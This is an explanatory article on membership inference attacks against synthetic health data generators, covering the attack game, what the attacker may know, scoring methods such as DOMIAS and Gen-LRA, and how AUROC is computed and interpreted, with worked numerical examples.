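# Membership inference attacks on synthetic health data generators: how the attacker's score and AUROC are defined and interpreted

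## What a membership inference attack on a synthetic health dataset is

A membership inference attack is an attempt to work out whether a particular person's record was in the data used to train a model. In health research, the model is often a generator, which learns from real patient records and produces artificial ones. A hospital or registry can give this synthetic dataset to outside researchers in place of the real records. Although no synthetic record belongs to a real patient, the dataset can still reveal who was in the training data. The custodian, who holds the real records, can test for this by running the attack on the synthetic data before release. Evaluators often report the result as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 when the attacker does no better than chance and 1 when the attacker perfectly separates training records from other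 records.

### From patient records to synthetic ones

Synthetic health data is meant to widen access, because privacy rules keep most patient data away from most researchers and getting permission is slow. Goncalves, Ray and colleagues (2020) compared several generators on US cancer registry data covering more than 360,000 cases in *Generation and evaluation of synthetic patient data*. One of the generators was a Bayesian network. In training, it first works out from the real records which variables depend on which, then fills in a table of probabilities for each variable, given the variable it depends on. To make an artificial patient, it draws a value for the first variable, looks up the matching row for the next, and draws again until the record is complete. A generative adversarial network (GAN) instead uses two neural networks. One produces artificial records while the other, the discriminator,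 tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other.

Several health bodies already release data of this kind. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, list synthetic COVID-19 data from the US National Institutes of Health, cardiovascular data from Britain's Clinical Practice Research Datalink and birth records from Israel's national registry, among others. (Some generators use only public statistics and clinical guidelines. They have no patient records in training, so the membership question doesn't arise for them.)

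Synthetic records can expose patients in the training data, even though no synthetic record is meant to correspond to any one patient. This can happen when the generator overfits, meaning that it fits its training records more closely than the population they came from. In the extreme case, it memorises training records and outputs exact or near copies of them.

Suppose a hospital trains a generator on 1,000 of its cancer patients and releases 1,000 synthetic records. One of the real patients is a 31-year-old man with a tumour that normally appears after 60, and only about one cancer patient in 20,000 has a profile like his. A generator that had learned only the general pattern would produce such a record about once in twenty releases of this size, but this release contains three. Anyone who knows the man's details and how rare they are has good reason to think he was in the training data.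 Three near-copies of a 68-year-old woman with a common breast cancer would be very little evidence that she was in it, because many patients have similar records.

Unusual patients seem to be more exposed than others. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, found that when generators lacked explicit privacy protection, an attacker could guess with confidence whether an outlier's record was in the training data. Better engineering would not always fix this. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, point out that a generator may have to memorise some outliers if its users need very faithful data.

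### The attack as a game

Researchers usually write the attack down as a game between the custodian and an attacker. The version common in health research, which El Emam, Mosquera and Fang (2022), in *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data*, describe and refine, comes down to five steps:

1. The custodian splits the real records at random into a training part and a held-out part.
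2. The custodian trains the generator on the training part only and draws a synthetic dataset from it.
3. The attacker receives the synthetic dataset and a target record, which is a real record from one of the two parts.
4. The attacker says "member" (the record was in training) or "non-member" (it was held out).
5. The custodian, who knows the split, checks the answer, and then repeats steps 3 to 5 with other targets.

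All the targets together form the attack set. If it contains 500 members and 500 held-out records, an attacker who guesses at random gets about 500 of the 1,000 right. The held-out records act as a control group: they come from the same hospital and the same kind of patient, so an attacker can't succeed just by recognising that a record looks like the training data in general. In practice, most attackers first give each target an attack score, where a higher score means "more likely a member", and then apply a cut-off to decide yes or no.

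The custodian's own analyst normally plays the attacker. El Emam and his co-authors wrote in 2022 that they knew of no real-world membership attack on a synthetic dataset. The result of the game is therefore an estimate of what a real attacker could do.

Stadler and colleagues use a different game, in which the attacker picks the target first. The custodian draws all but one of the training records at random, then tosses a coin to decide whether the last record is the target or another random record. The custodian then trains the generator and publishes its output. Each repeat of the game keeps the same target but trains a new generator, so the result describes the risk to that one person across many generators. The five-step version instead gives one figure for a single trained generator, pooled over many people.

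### When membership is sensitive

The attacker in the game already holds the target record, so what they learn from membership depends on who is in the training dataset. Membership reveals almost nothing if the generator was trained on a broad sample of the general population, but if it was trained only on patients with one disease, membership reveals that the target has been diagnosed with that disease.

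van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, give the example of an insurer that obtains a hospital's synthetic cancer dataset and wants to know whether an applicant was among the patients behind it. For El Emam and colleagues the example is an HIV study, where membership shows that a person has HIV, or at least that they took part in the study, and both are private. (The usual test fits this story badly, since its held-out patients have HIV too.) Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, draw the same line between general and disease-specific cohorts, and add cohorts from a single medical centre to the sensitive side. They studied diagnostic models and not generators, but the reasoning carries over unchanged.

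The attack also has uses that patients might welcome. In *LOGAN*, Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) suggest that a regulator could use it to support a suspicion that someone trained a model on personal data without a legal basis.

Privacy researchers separate membership disclosure from two neighbours, and Pilgram and colleagues define all three:

- Membership disclosure happens when an attacker can tell that a person's record was in the training data.
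- Attribute disclosure happens when an attacker can infer a sensitive fact about a person, such as a diagnosis, from the dataset and from what they already know about that person.
- Identity disclosure happens when an attacker can correctly attach a person's identity to a record.

The HIV example shows that learning that a person is in a dataset can also reveal a health fact about them. But an attacker can sometimes infer such facts without the person being in the dataset. If a synthetic dataset shows that heavy smokers tend to develop a certain lung disease, an attacker can make a good guess about any heavy smoker, including people whose records the custodian never had. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, argue that no useful model can prevent such inferences, because they follow from facts about the whole population.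 The custodian can, however, control the extra risk that a person takes on by being in the training data, and membership inference is a narrow measure of that risk. *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models* notes that a membership attack gives the attacker only one fact about each victim, while a successful identity attack generally gives many.

### What the attacker may hold

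A result from the game is hard to interpret without knowing what information the attacker had. The weakest attacker has only the target record and the synthetic dataset. This attacker can see where the synthetic records cluster, but van Breugel and colleagues argue that they can't tell whether a cluster comes from overfitting or from a real concentration of similar patients. For example, the three near-copies of the 31-year-old are suspicious only if the attacker knows that patients like him are rare.

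The attacker gets that knowledge from reference data, which are real records from the same population that were not used in training. Researchers disagree about whether attackers would have such data. Van Breugel and his co-authors think custodians should assume they would, because a custodian cannot control what an attacker collects elsewhere. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) names public records, social media and earlier data breaches as possible sources. El Emam's group doubts that an attacker would often have a large reference set from the right population. Availability probably varies with the disease, since hospital discharge files cover common conditions well, while a rare-disease registry may hold nearly every record that exists. Evaluators can also lack reference data. *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving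 synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation*, a test of generators for gene-activity data, includes attacks with reference data on only one of its two cancer datasets because the other was too small to spare any records.

An attacker may also know which algorithm the custodian used without having the trained generator. The attacker can then train shadow models, which are imitations of the target generator whose training records the attacker knows. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) describes the procedure. The attacker draws many training sets from the reference data and puts the target record into half of them. They train the same kind of generator on each set and draw a synthetic dataset from each generator. They then train a classifier to tell whether a synthetic dataset came from a generator trained on the target record, and apply it to the custodian's actual release. Scassola, Coser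 and Saccani, who work for a company that sells a generator, consider these attacks the most sensitive available but impractical for routine checks. The attacks can take hundreds of training runs, and one evaluation cited in the paper needed 75,000 records in total to attack generators with training sets of 1,000.

An attacker with the most access has the trained model itself and can either query it at will or inspect its internal parameters. This access can make the attack much more accurate. Hayes and colleagues attacked a GAN trained on a random 10% of a collection of face photographs. An attacker who could use the GAN's discriminator identified the training images perfectly. When the attacker saw only generated images, about 40% of their picks were correct, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

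Custodians can avoid the worst of this by publishing the synthetic data and keeping the model private, and both van Breugel's group and Stadler's design their attacks for that case. Ganev and De Cristofaro think it is becoming less typical. They say that vendors up to about 2022 mostly produced one synthetic dataset and discarded the model, whereas newer products let customers query the model and generate as many datasets as they like. If an attack fails with only one synthetic dataset, that is weak evidence that a newer product is safe.

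Papers define the standard labels for these levels differently. In the clinical time series paper, a "black-box" attacker has only generated data, a "partial black-box" attacker also has reference data, and a "white-box" attacker can also read the model's parameters. Ganev and De Cristofaro use "black-box" for an attacker who can query the trained model, which gives much more access than a single released file. A paper's list of what the attacker had is therefore a safer guide than the label.

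The attacker in the game often has the complete target record, while a real attacker might know only a person's age, sex, postcode and a hospital admission date. Pilgram and colleagues recommend that custodians decide which attributes an attacker could plausibly know and base the test on those. In their simulation, the estimated membership risk fell on average as the test used more attributes, so using the complete record was not the cautious choice. Perhaps the extra fields mostly add noise when the attacker looks for matches.

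### How the attack reached health data

Research on membership inference began in genetics. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed that they could tell whether a person's DNA was in a pooled sample even when that person had contributed only around 0.1% of it. At each of many thousands of genetic markers, they checked whether the person's genotype was closer to the pool or to a reference population, then added up the tiny differences. Publishing only summary statistics therefore did not hide who had taken part in a study. Shokri and colleagues described their problem as essentially the same, with a trained classifier in place of the pool. They introduced shadow models and reached over 70% accuracy on Texas hospital discharge records, compared with 50% for guessing. A year later, Hayes and colleagues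 presented the first membership inference attacks on generative models, using images that included retina scans of patients with diabetic eye disease. In 2022, Zhang, Yan and Malin presented an attack on synthetic health records. According to van Breugel and colleagues, the attack converts each record into a learned numerical representation, then measures how close it is to the synthetic records.

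## How the attacker scores a record

An attack score is a number $A(x)$ that the attacker computes for a target record $x$ from the synthetic dataset and, in some attacks, from reference data, shadow models or the generator itself. The attacker sets a threshold $\gamma$ and declares $x$ a member if $A(x) > \gamma$. Many recent papers, including *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2025), write the attack in this form. The attacks differ mainly in how they compute $A(x)$.

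The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It measures how often a member scores higher than a held-out record, so it stays the same if the attacker doubles every score or takes logarithms. For example, taking natural logarithms turns scores of 1, 4 and 9 into 0, 1.4 and 2.2, which are in the same order. For this reason, van Breugel and colleagues don't specify how their score should map onto a 0-to-1 scale. A new score can change the AUROC only if it reorders the records, for example by lowering the scores of patients who resemble many others.

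The threshold matters once the attacker has to answer yes or no. Goncalves and colleagues had their attacker call a patient a member if any synthetic record lay within a set distance of the patient's record. When they made that distance large enough, the attacker called everyone a member.

### Distance to the nearest synthetic record

The simplest score is minus the distance from the target to the closest synthetic record:

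$$A(x) = -\min_{s \in S} d(x, s)$$

Here $S$ is the synthetic dataset and $d$ is a distance measure. If the generator memorised the target and output a near-copy, the distance is almost zero and the score is close to its maximum. *Evidence-Conditioned Completion and Synthesis of Electronic Health Records* (2026) applies this score to single hospital visits, with one visit per patient.

The result depends heavily on the distance $d$. Hamming distance is the share of fields in which two records differ. It ignores the size of a numerical difference (*An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation*, 2026), so ages 70 and 71 are as far apart as ages 70 and 20. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each field. It needs numbers, so analysts usually give each category its own column of zeros and ones. Gower's distance is a compromise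 for records that contain both numbers and categories. Its usual form divides each numerical difference by the range of that variable, counts each category mismatch as 1, and averages over the fields.

Suppose each record has four fields: age, sex, diagnosis and length of stay. The synthetic record closest to patient 1 is one year older and stayed one day longer, and otherwise matches. The one closest to patient 2 matches on everything except sex. By Hamming distance, patient 1 is 0.5 away and patient 2 is 0.25 away, so patient 2 looks more like a member. By Gower's distance, with ages spanning 100 years and stays spanning 50 days, patient 1 is 0.0075 away and patient 2 is 0.25 away, so patient 1 looks more like a member.

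Euclidean distance has a similar problem with units. If age is in years, a five-year gap adds 25 to the squared distance, while a difference in sex adds 2 (one column drops from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1). If the analyst first divides age by 100, the same gap adds 0.0025, and a difference in sex affects the distance far more than the age gap does.

For hospital histories, the distance between two records also depends on how the analyst treats the order of visits. Suppose a real patient has diabetes recorded at the first visit and kidney failure at the second, and a synthetic patient has the same diagnoses in reverse. If the analyst reduces each history to a list of its codes, the two are identical. If the analyst compares the histories visit by visit and counts the codes that appear in only one of each pair, the distance is 4. But visit-by-visit comparison can miss a copy, because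 one extra visit at the start of the synthetic history means that every later visit is compared with the wrong one. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, found both approaches among the tests for four generators of patient histories and concluded that the results are hard to compare.

A patient's data may be spread over several linked tables, such as one with a row for each patient and another with a row for each admission. An attacker who scores single rows can then miss a pattern across rows that reveals membership. In *Finding Connections*, Ward, Wang and Cheng (2026) built an example with customers and transactions in which only the number of transactions per customer revealed membership. Attacks on single tables did no better than guessing, while a score computed from all of a customer's linked rows reached an AUROC of 0.999.

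### Counting the synthetic records nearby

The nearest synthetic record might be close by luck, so another approach is to count how many synthetic records lie near the target. With $n$ synthetic records $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a chosen radius $t$, the Monte Carlo score is the share that fall within the radius:

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[d(x, s_i) \le t]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. A kernel density estimate (KDE) replaces the hard edge with a smooth one: each synthetic record contributes a small bell curve $K_h$ of width $h$, and the score is the average height of the curves at $x$:

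$$\hat{p}_G(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x - s_i)$$

Both formulas estimate $p_G(x)$, the density of the generator's output around the target. Van Breugel and colleagues treat the nearest-distance score as a rough proxy for this density, since a point in a dense region usually has a synthetic record nearby.

These scores depend on the choice of distance measure. Van Breugel's group report that earlier work by Hilprecht and colleagues got much better results from Euclidean distance after compressing each record into a few summary variables with principal component analysis.

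### Dividing by the population density

Because density alone can't separate overfitting from a real concentration of similar patients, van Breugel and colleagues divide it by the density of the real population, $p_R(x)$, which the attacker estimates from reference data. Their attack is called DOMIAS, and its score is:

$$A(x) = \frac{p_G(x)}{p_R(x)}$$

Suppose a hospital releases 1,000 synthetic records and the attacker has 10,000 reference records. For simplicity, let density mean the share of records within a fixed radius of the patient's record. A common patient has 20 synthetic records and 200 reference records within that radius, and a rare patient has 4 synthetic records and 10 reference records.

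| | Synthetic density | Population density | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common patient | 0.020 | 0.020 | 1 |
| Rare patient | 0.004 | 0.001 | 4 |

The common patient ranks first by raw density, because 0.020 is larger than 0.004, but the rare patient ranks first by the ratio. Synthetic records like the rare patient's are four times as frequent as expected from the population, while those like the common patient's are exactly as frequent as expected. An attacker who used raw density would conclude that rare patients are safe, even though the generator may have overfitted to them.

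A second advantage of the ratio is that, unlike raw density, it doesn't depend on how the analyst expresses the data. Suppose the only variable is length of stay, and the synthetic density is 0.10 per day at 2 days and 0.01 per day at 40 days. Raw density ranks the 2-day patient first. If the analyst switches to the logarithm of the stay, as analysts often do with skewed variables, each density is multiplied by the length of the stay, because a one-day interval covers much less of the log scale at 40 days than at 2. The densities become 0.20 and 0.40, so the 40-day patient now ranks first, even though the patients and the generator haven't changed.

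The population densities undergo the same multiplication, so it cancels. If they were 0.10 and 0.0025 per day, they become 0.20 and 0.10, and the ratios are 1 and 4 on both scales. The proof in the paper is the general version of this. For any invertible change of variables $g$ with Jacobian $J$ (the local stretching factor), both densities are divided by $|J(x)|$:

$$\frac{p_G(x)/|J(x)|}{p_R(x)/|J(x)|} = \frac{p_G(x)}{p_R(x)}$$

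This holds for the true densities. A real attacker has to estimate them, and the estimates depend on how the data are encoded. For example, a kernel of fixed width covers different patients on a log scale than on a scale of days. Ward, Wang and Cheng found that kernel estimates did poorly when each category had its own column and worked best when each category was a single number.

The ratio is also hardest to estimate where it is most useful. If the attacker in the example had only 1,000 reference records, they would find one near the rare patient on average, but about 37% of the time they would find none and have to divide by zero. Smoothing avoids the division by zero but doesn't supply the missing information.

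Several other scores are versions of the same ratio. One, the Data Plagiarism Index, takes the target's nearest neighbours from the synthetic and reference data together and divides the number of synthetic ones by the number of reference ones. Another subtracts distances where DOMIAS divides densities:

$$A(x) = \min_{r \in R} d(x, r) - \min_{s \in S} d(x, s)$$

Here $R$ is the reference data, and the score is high when the nearest synthetic record is closer than the nearest real one. (Ward, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, print this formula with a minus sign before both distances, which looks like a slip, since it would mark rare patients down twice.)

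The attacker can also train a classifier to tell synthetic records from reference records and use its output as the score. With equal numbers of each, a perfect classifier outputs $p_G(x)/(p_G(x)+p_R(x))$, which is 0.5 for the common patient and 0.8 for the rare one. This output rises with the ratio $p_G(x)/p_R(x)$, so a perfect classifier would have the same AUROC as DOMIAS.

### What DOMIAS found in experiments

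Van Breugel and colleagues ran most of their tests on California housing data, which has 20,640 records with 8 variables. The generator was usually a TVAE, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild records, then produces new records from random compressed values. They tested each attack on equal numbers of members and held-out records and averaged the results over eight runs.

To find the source of the improvement, the attack was tested with one part changed at a time, using 500 training records. Replacing raw density with the ratio gave the largest gain. Replacing the kernel estimate with a neural network estimate helped further, but only with plenty of data. With few reference records, the kernel estimate was better because small errors in the denominator produce large errors in the score. All the attacks also improved as the number of released synthetic records grew. Results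 for heart-failure patients were noisier but showed the same trends.

The attacker needs only rough knowledge of the population. In one test the attacker had no reference records, only the mean and standard deviation of a single variable, and still did better than with raw density. In another, the generator's training data contained only patients with diabetes, while the reference data also included patients without it. The attack got weaker as the share of patients without diabetes rose towards 80%, but for small and moderate shares it still beat the same attack without reference data.

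More training records made every attack weaker. With large training sets, the AUROC fell almost to 0.5, as one would expect if the signal comes from overfitting. Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Risk In Context*, later found the same pattern with very small training sets drawn from 35 public tables. For TVAE, the highest AUROC among 13 attacks fell from 0.668 with 32 training records to 0.587 with 128. But for SMOTE, which makes new records by interpolating between real neighbours, it stayed near 0.83 at every size. So a larger training set probably weakens attacks only when the generator learns general patterns from it.

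The heart-failure dataset had 35 variables for 40,300 patients, a distinct minority of whom took angiotensin II receptor blockers, a type of blood pressure drug. DOMIAS was considerably more accurate on this minority than on patients overall. As in the worked example, most of the older attacks wrongly made the minority look less exposed, because they give higher scores to records in high-density regions and these patients are in a low-density one.

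An attacker can also label only the highest-scoring patients as members. Of the 20% of patients in the heart-failure attack set with the highest DOMIAS scores, 86.2% were members. The figure for the older attacks was between 51.0% and 74.9%, and guessing would give 50%.

### Why a likelihood ratio is the best score

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, explains why the best score is a ratio. Suppose an attacker is willing to wrongly accuse 10% of held-out records. This share is the false positive rate (FPR). The attacker wants the highest possible true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of members they catch. Suppose also that they know how common each kind of record is in both groups:

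| Kind of record | Share of members | Share of held-out records | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unusual | 12% | 4% | 3 |
| Unusual | 12% | 6% | 2 |
| Common | 76% | 90% | 0.84 |

If the attacker accuses everyone in the first two rows, they catch 24% of members at an FPR of 10%. If they accuse only common patients until they reach the same FPR, they catch only about 8%. Accusing a kind of record adds its held-out share to the FPR and its member share to the fraction of members caught, so the attacker should start with the highest ratio of member share to held-out share and work down. By the lemma, no other rule catches more members at the same FPR. Since this is true at every FPR, scoring records by the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC.

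The lemma assumes that the attacker knows both distributions, and a real attacker knows neither. The population distribution is the easier one to estimate. The harder part is to work out what the synthetic dataset $S$ implies about the members. The ideal score has two equivalent forms:

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{member}, S)}{p_R(x)} = \frac{p(S \mid x \text{ in training})}{p(S)}$$

The left side is how much more common records like $x$ are among members than in the population, given the synthetic data. The right side is how much more likely this synthetic dataset becomes if $x$ was in the training data. The two sides are equal by Bayes' theorem, but they lead to different attacks.

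DOMIAS approximates the left side, with the generator's output density standing in for the members' distribution. That works well in one simple case. Suppose the generator copies a training record 30% of the time and otherwise draws a fresh patient from the true population. Then $p_G = 0.7\,p_R + 0.3\,p_M$, where $p_M$ is the distribution of the training records, and the DOMIAS score is:

$$\frac{p_G(x)}{p_R(x)} = 0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{p_M(x)}{p_R(x)}$$

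The rare patient's DOMIAS score of 4 corresponds to an ideal ratio of 11, and the common patient's score of 1 to an ideal ratio of 1. DOMIAS always ranks records in the same order as the ideal ratio, so it has the same AUROC. But if the generator blurs its copies, the extra synthetic records fall some distance from the training records that caused them, and the two measures can rank records differently.

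### How much one record changes the likelihood

Ward, Wang and Cheng argue that DOMIAS tests the wrong hypothesis. It checks whether the target lies in a region with too many synthetic records, and they would rather check whether adding this particular record helps to explain the synthetic data. Their attack, Gen-LRA, is an approximation to the right side of the ideal score. The attacker fits a kernel density to the reference data $R$, adds the target to $R$, fits the density again, and checks how much more likely the nearby synthetic records have become:

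$$A(x) = \sum_{s \in S_k(x)} \log \frac{\hat{p}_{R+x}(s)}{\hat{p}_R(s)}$$

Here $\hat{p}_R$ is the density fitted to the reference data alone, $\hat{p}_{R+x}$ is the density with the target added, and $S_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ synthetic records closest to the target, with $k = 10$ by default. Adding the target barely changes the density at more distant synthetic records, so including them would mostly add noise.

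With $m$ reference records, adding the target gives every kernel a weight of $1/(m+1)$, and each nearby synthetic record $s$ adds approximately this much to the score:

$$\frac{K_h(s-x) - \hat{p}_R(s)}{(m+1)\,\hat{p}_R(s)}$$

A synthetic record raises the score if it is close to the target (a large numerator) in a region where real patients are scarce (a small denominator). For example, if $m = 999$ and the target's bell curve has height 0.5 at a synthetic record, a reference density of 0.01 there means the record adds $(0.5-0.01)/(1000 \times 0.01) = 0.049$ to the score. If the reference density is 0.5, the record adds nothing. Gen-LRA therefore corrects for how common the patient is, as DOMIAS does, but at several synthetic records around the target rather than once at the target itself.

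A simulation with 40 variables tested this by controlling how the generator memorised. Half of the synthetic records were copies of training records with noise added. With little noise, nearest distance, DOMIAS and Gen-LRA all reached an AUROC of about 0.69, as the mixture argument suggests. With moderate noise, nearest distance and DOMIAS lost most of their signal, while Gen-LRA kept more of it by adding up weak evidence from ten neighbours. With heavy noise, every attack did no better than chance.

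DOMIAS and Gen-LRA both seem to approximate the same ideal ratio, and Gen-LRA's approximation seems to handle blurred copies better. It is less clear that DOMIAS tests the wrong hypothesis. Gen-LRA also makes a crude assumption, treating the synthetic data as if it came from a kernel density. In the Gen-LRA paper's benchmark on real generators, Gen-LRA came first more often than any other attack, but not in most runs.

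### Learning the score from examples

The shadow-model attack estimates the right side of the ideal ratio by simulation. Its classifier compares synthetic datasets made with and without the target in training, usually after the attacker has reduced each dataset to summary statistics or histograms. The score is the classifier's output for the custodian's actual release:

$$A(x) = c_x(S) \approx P(x \text{ in training} \mid S)$$

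The subscript is there because each target needs its own classifier. Pooling many patients into one AUROC treats their scores as comparable, but some targets' classifiers may be better calibrated than others, so a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing for two different patients.

*Aim High, Stay Private* (2025), a study of behavioural health data, uses a simpler version with one statistic. The attacker repeatedly generates synthetic data with and without the target in the training data, records the distance from the target to the nearest synthetic record each time, and picks the threshold that best separates the two cases. If the nearest record in a fresh synthetic dataset is closer than this threshold, the attacker classifies the target as a member. This fixes a weakness of the plain distance score, because the attacker now knows what distance to expect when this patient isn't in the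 training data.

Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, avoid shadow models altogether. They compute the Gower distance $d$ from each real record to its nearest synthetic record, then fit one kernel density to the distances of known members and another to those of known non-members. The score is:

$$P(\text{member} \mid d) = \frac{\text{KDE}_{\text{member}}(d)}{\text{KDE}_{\text{member}}(d) + \text{KDE}_{\text{non-member}}(d)}$$

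If the member density at some distance is 6 and the non-member density is 2, the probability of membership is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. The formula is Bayes' theorem with a prior of one half, so it assumes that members and non-members are equally common. The probability depends only on the ratio of the two densities, which is a likelihood ratio for the distance alone. Two patients with the same $d$ therefore get the same score, even if one has a common record and the other a rare one.

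This is called the "True Distribution Attack". It requires the real membership labels, so only the custodian can run it. The distances had to be calculated once, which took 30 to 90 minutes. The attack then took between about two seconds and 15 minutes for test sets of 48,000 to 278,000 records, depending on the hardware and the dataset. A shadow-model attack on the same datasets took roughly 5 to 21 hours to classify ten records.

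On MIMIC-IV, a US hospital dataset, the attack's accuracy ranged from 59% to 89% depending on the generator. On UK census data, it was close to 50% for four of the six generators. The census records have only categorical fields, so the distances took only 7 to 14 different values, and large groups of people had tied scores.

The highest attack accuracy was 97.5%, against a Bayesian network trained on about 460,000 Texas hospital records. This is surprising because such a network stores probability tables, and attacks usually become less accurate with so much training data. The result might reflect real leakage, but an attack can also be this accurate without any memorisation if the two halves of the data differ in some other way, such as by hospital or date.

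The "Realistic Attack" is for an outsider without labels. The attacker picks a cut-off distance, treats records closer than that as members and the rest as non-members, and fits the two densities to those groups. Pathak and colleagues report that at higher cut-offs this gives a better F1 score (a measure that depends on a threshold) than calling every closer record a member. But they note that the resulting probability always falls as distance rises. It therefore ranks the records in the same order as minus the distance does, so its AUROC can't be higher, and the gain in F1 comes from using a different threshold.

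### When the attacker has the model

An attacker with the trained generator may not need to estimate its density, because many generators can compute the probability of a record directly. Generators of patient histories often write each record as a sequence of codes $x_1, \dots, x_L$ and predict each code from the earlier ones. The score is then the log-likelihood:

$$A(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

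Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The model's loss on the record is the negative of this sum, so a low loss means a high score. Training lowers the loss on training records, and the attacker hopes that it stays noticeably higher on other records.

This score is still a raw density, although it is exact, and it has the same flaw. A history of three codes that the model gives a probability of 0.5 each scores −2.1, and one with three codes at 0.05 each scores −9.0. The first patient will probably rank above the second whether or not either was in the training data. Long histories also score lower than short ones, unless the attacker averages over the codes.

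A partial remedy is to score only the codes to which the model gives the lowest probabilities. Almost any model predicts common codes well, so a rare code with a high probability is better evidence of memorisation than a common one. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) uses the average log-probability of the least likely tokens (the units in which a record is written) as its score. Members scored slightly higher than other patients on the model it tested, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

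A custodian can more directly remove the effect of how common or rare a patient is. Stibbe and colleagues added one of two labels, A or B, at random to the end of each patient's history before training. Their score was $2\pi - 1$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model gave to the correct label. Because the label is unrelated to the patient's health, the custodian in effect knows the denominator of the ratio exactly, and a model that hasn't memorised the label can't do better than chance, however common or rare the patient is.

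The method was tested on a model deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients. The average score was 0.969 for those patients and −0.002 for held-out ones, so the method can detect extreme memorisation. It hasn't yet been tested on a realistically trained model, and an outside attacker couldn't use it because they wouldn't know the labels.

### Different scores find different patients

The choice of score affects both how many patients look exposed and which ones. In *SoK*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) compared membership attacks with reconstruction attacks, in which the attacker knows part of a record and uses the synthetic data to fill in the rest. To make the two comparable, they turned reconstruction into a membership test. Both kinds of attack produced almost the same ranking of generators from safest to riskiest, but they gave different results for about a third of individual records.

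Ward, Yang and colleagues found similar disagreement among eight attacks that use only synthetic and reference data. Across nine generators and 57 datasets, the attacks' scores were often only weakly correlated. The most successful attack had the highest AUROC in only 16.2% of runs. Combining several scores gave a better average rank than any single score, but no combination was best in every case.

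## What AUROC measures and why a random attacker gets 0.5

The number of accusations an attacker makes from the same scores depends on the threshold, and a custodian can't know which threshold a real attacker would choose. The ROC curve therefore shows the attacker's TPR and FPR at every threshold, and the AUROC is the area under that curve.

### Building the ROC curve

Suppose an attack set contains five members and five held-out records with these scores:

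- Members: 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3
- Held-out records: 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1

With a threshold above 0.9, the attacker accuses nobody, so the TPR and the FPR are both 0. When the threshold drops just below 0.9, the attacker accuses one of the five members and the TPR rises to 0.2. Just below 0.8, they also accuse a held-out record, and the FPR rises to 0.2. The threshold keeps dropping until the attacker accuses everyone:

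| Threshold just below | Newly accused | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | a member | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | a held-out record | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | a member | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | a member | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | a held-out record | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | one of each | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | a member | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | a held-out record | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | a held-out record | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve starts at (0, 0) and joins these points, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. Each newly accused member moves the curve up by 0.2, and each newly accused held-out record moves it right by 0.2. A member and a held-out record both score 0.4, so no threshold can separate them and the curve moves up and right in one diagonal step.

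The area under the curve is the total area of five vertical strips, each 0.2 wide. Their average heights from left to right are 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 1 and 1. These add up to 3.5, and multiplying by the width gives an AUROC of 0.70. If every member had scored above every held-out record, the curve would have gone straight up to a TPR of 1 before moving right, and the area would have been 1.

### The area as a probability

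The AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen member has a higher score than a randomly chosen held-out record, with a tie counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(A_M > A_H) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(A_M = A_H)$$

Here $A_M$ is the score of a random member and $A_H$ that of a random held-out record. The example has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The member with 0.9 outscores all five held-out records, and the members with 0.7 and 0.6 outscore four each. The member with 0.4 outscores two and ties with one, which counts as 2.5 because a tie counts as half. The member with 0.3 outscores two. The total is 5 + 4 + 4 + 2.5 + 2 = 17.5, and 17.5/25 is again 0.70.

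The two definitions agree because each strip under the curve belongs to one held-out record, and its height is the share of members that outscore that record. For example, one member in five outscores the held-out record that scored 0.8, so that record's strip has a height of 0.2. When a member and a held-out record tie, the curve crosses the strip diagonally, so the tie adds half as much area as if the member had scored higher.

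Comparing every pair is slow for a large attack set, since 10,000 records of each kind make 100 million pairs. Software usually sorts the records instead. It ranks all $m$ members and $n$ held-out records together from the lowest score to the highest, gives tied records their average rank, and adds up the members' ranks to get $R$. Then:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{R - m(m+1)/2}{mn}$$

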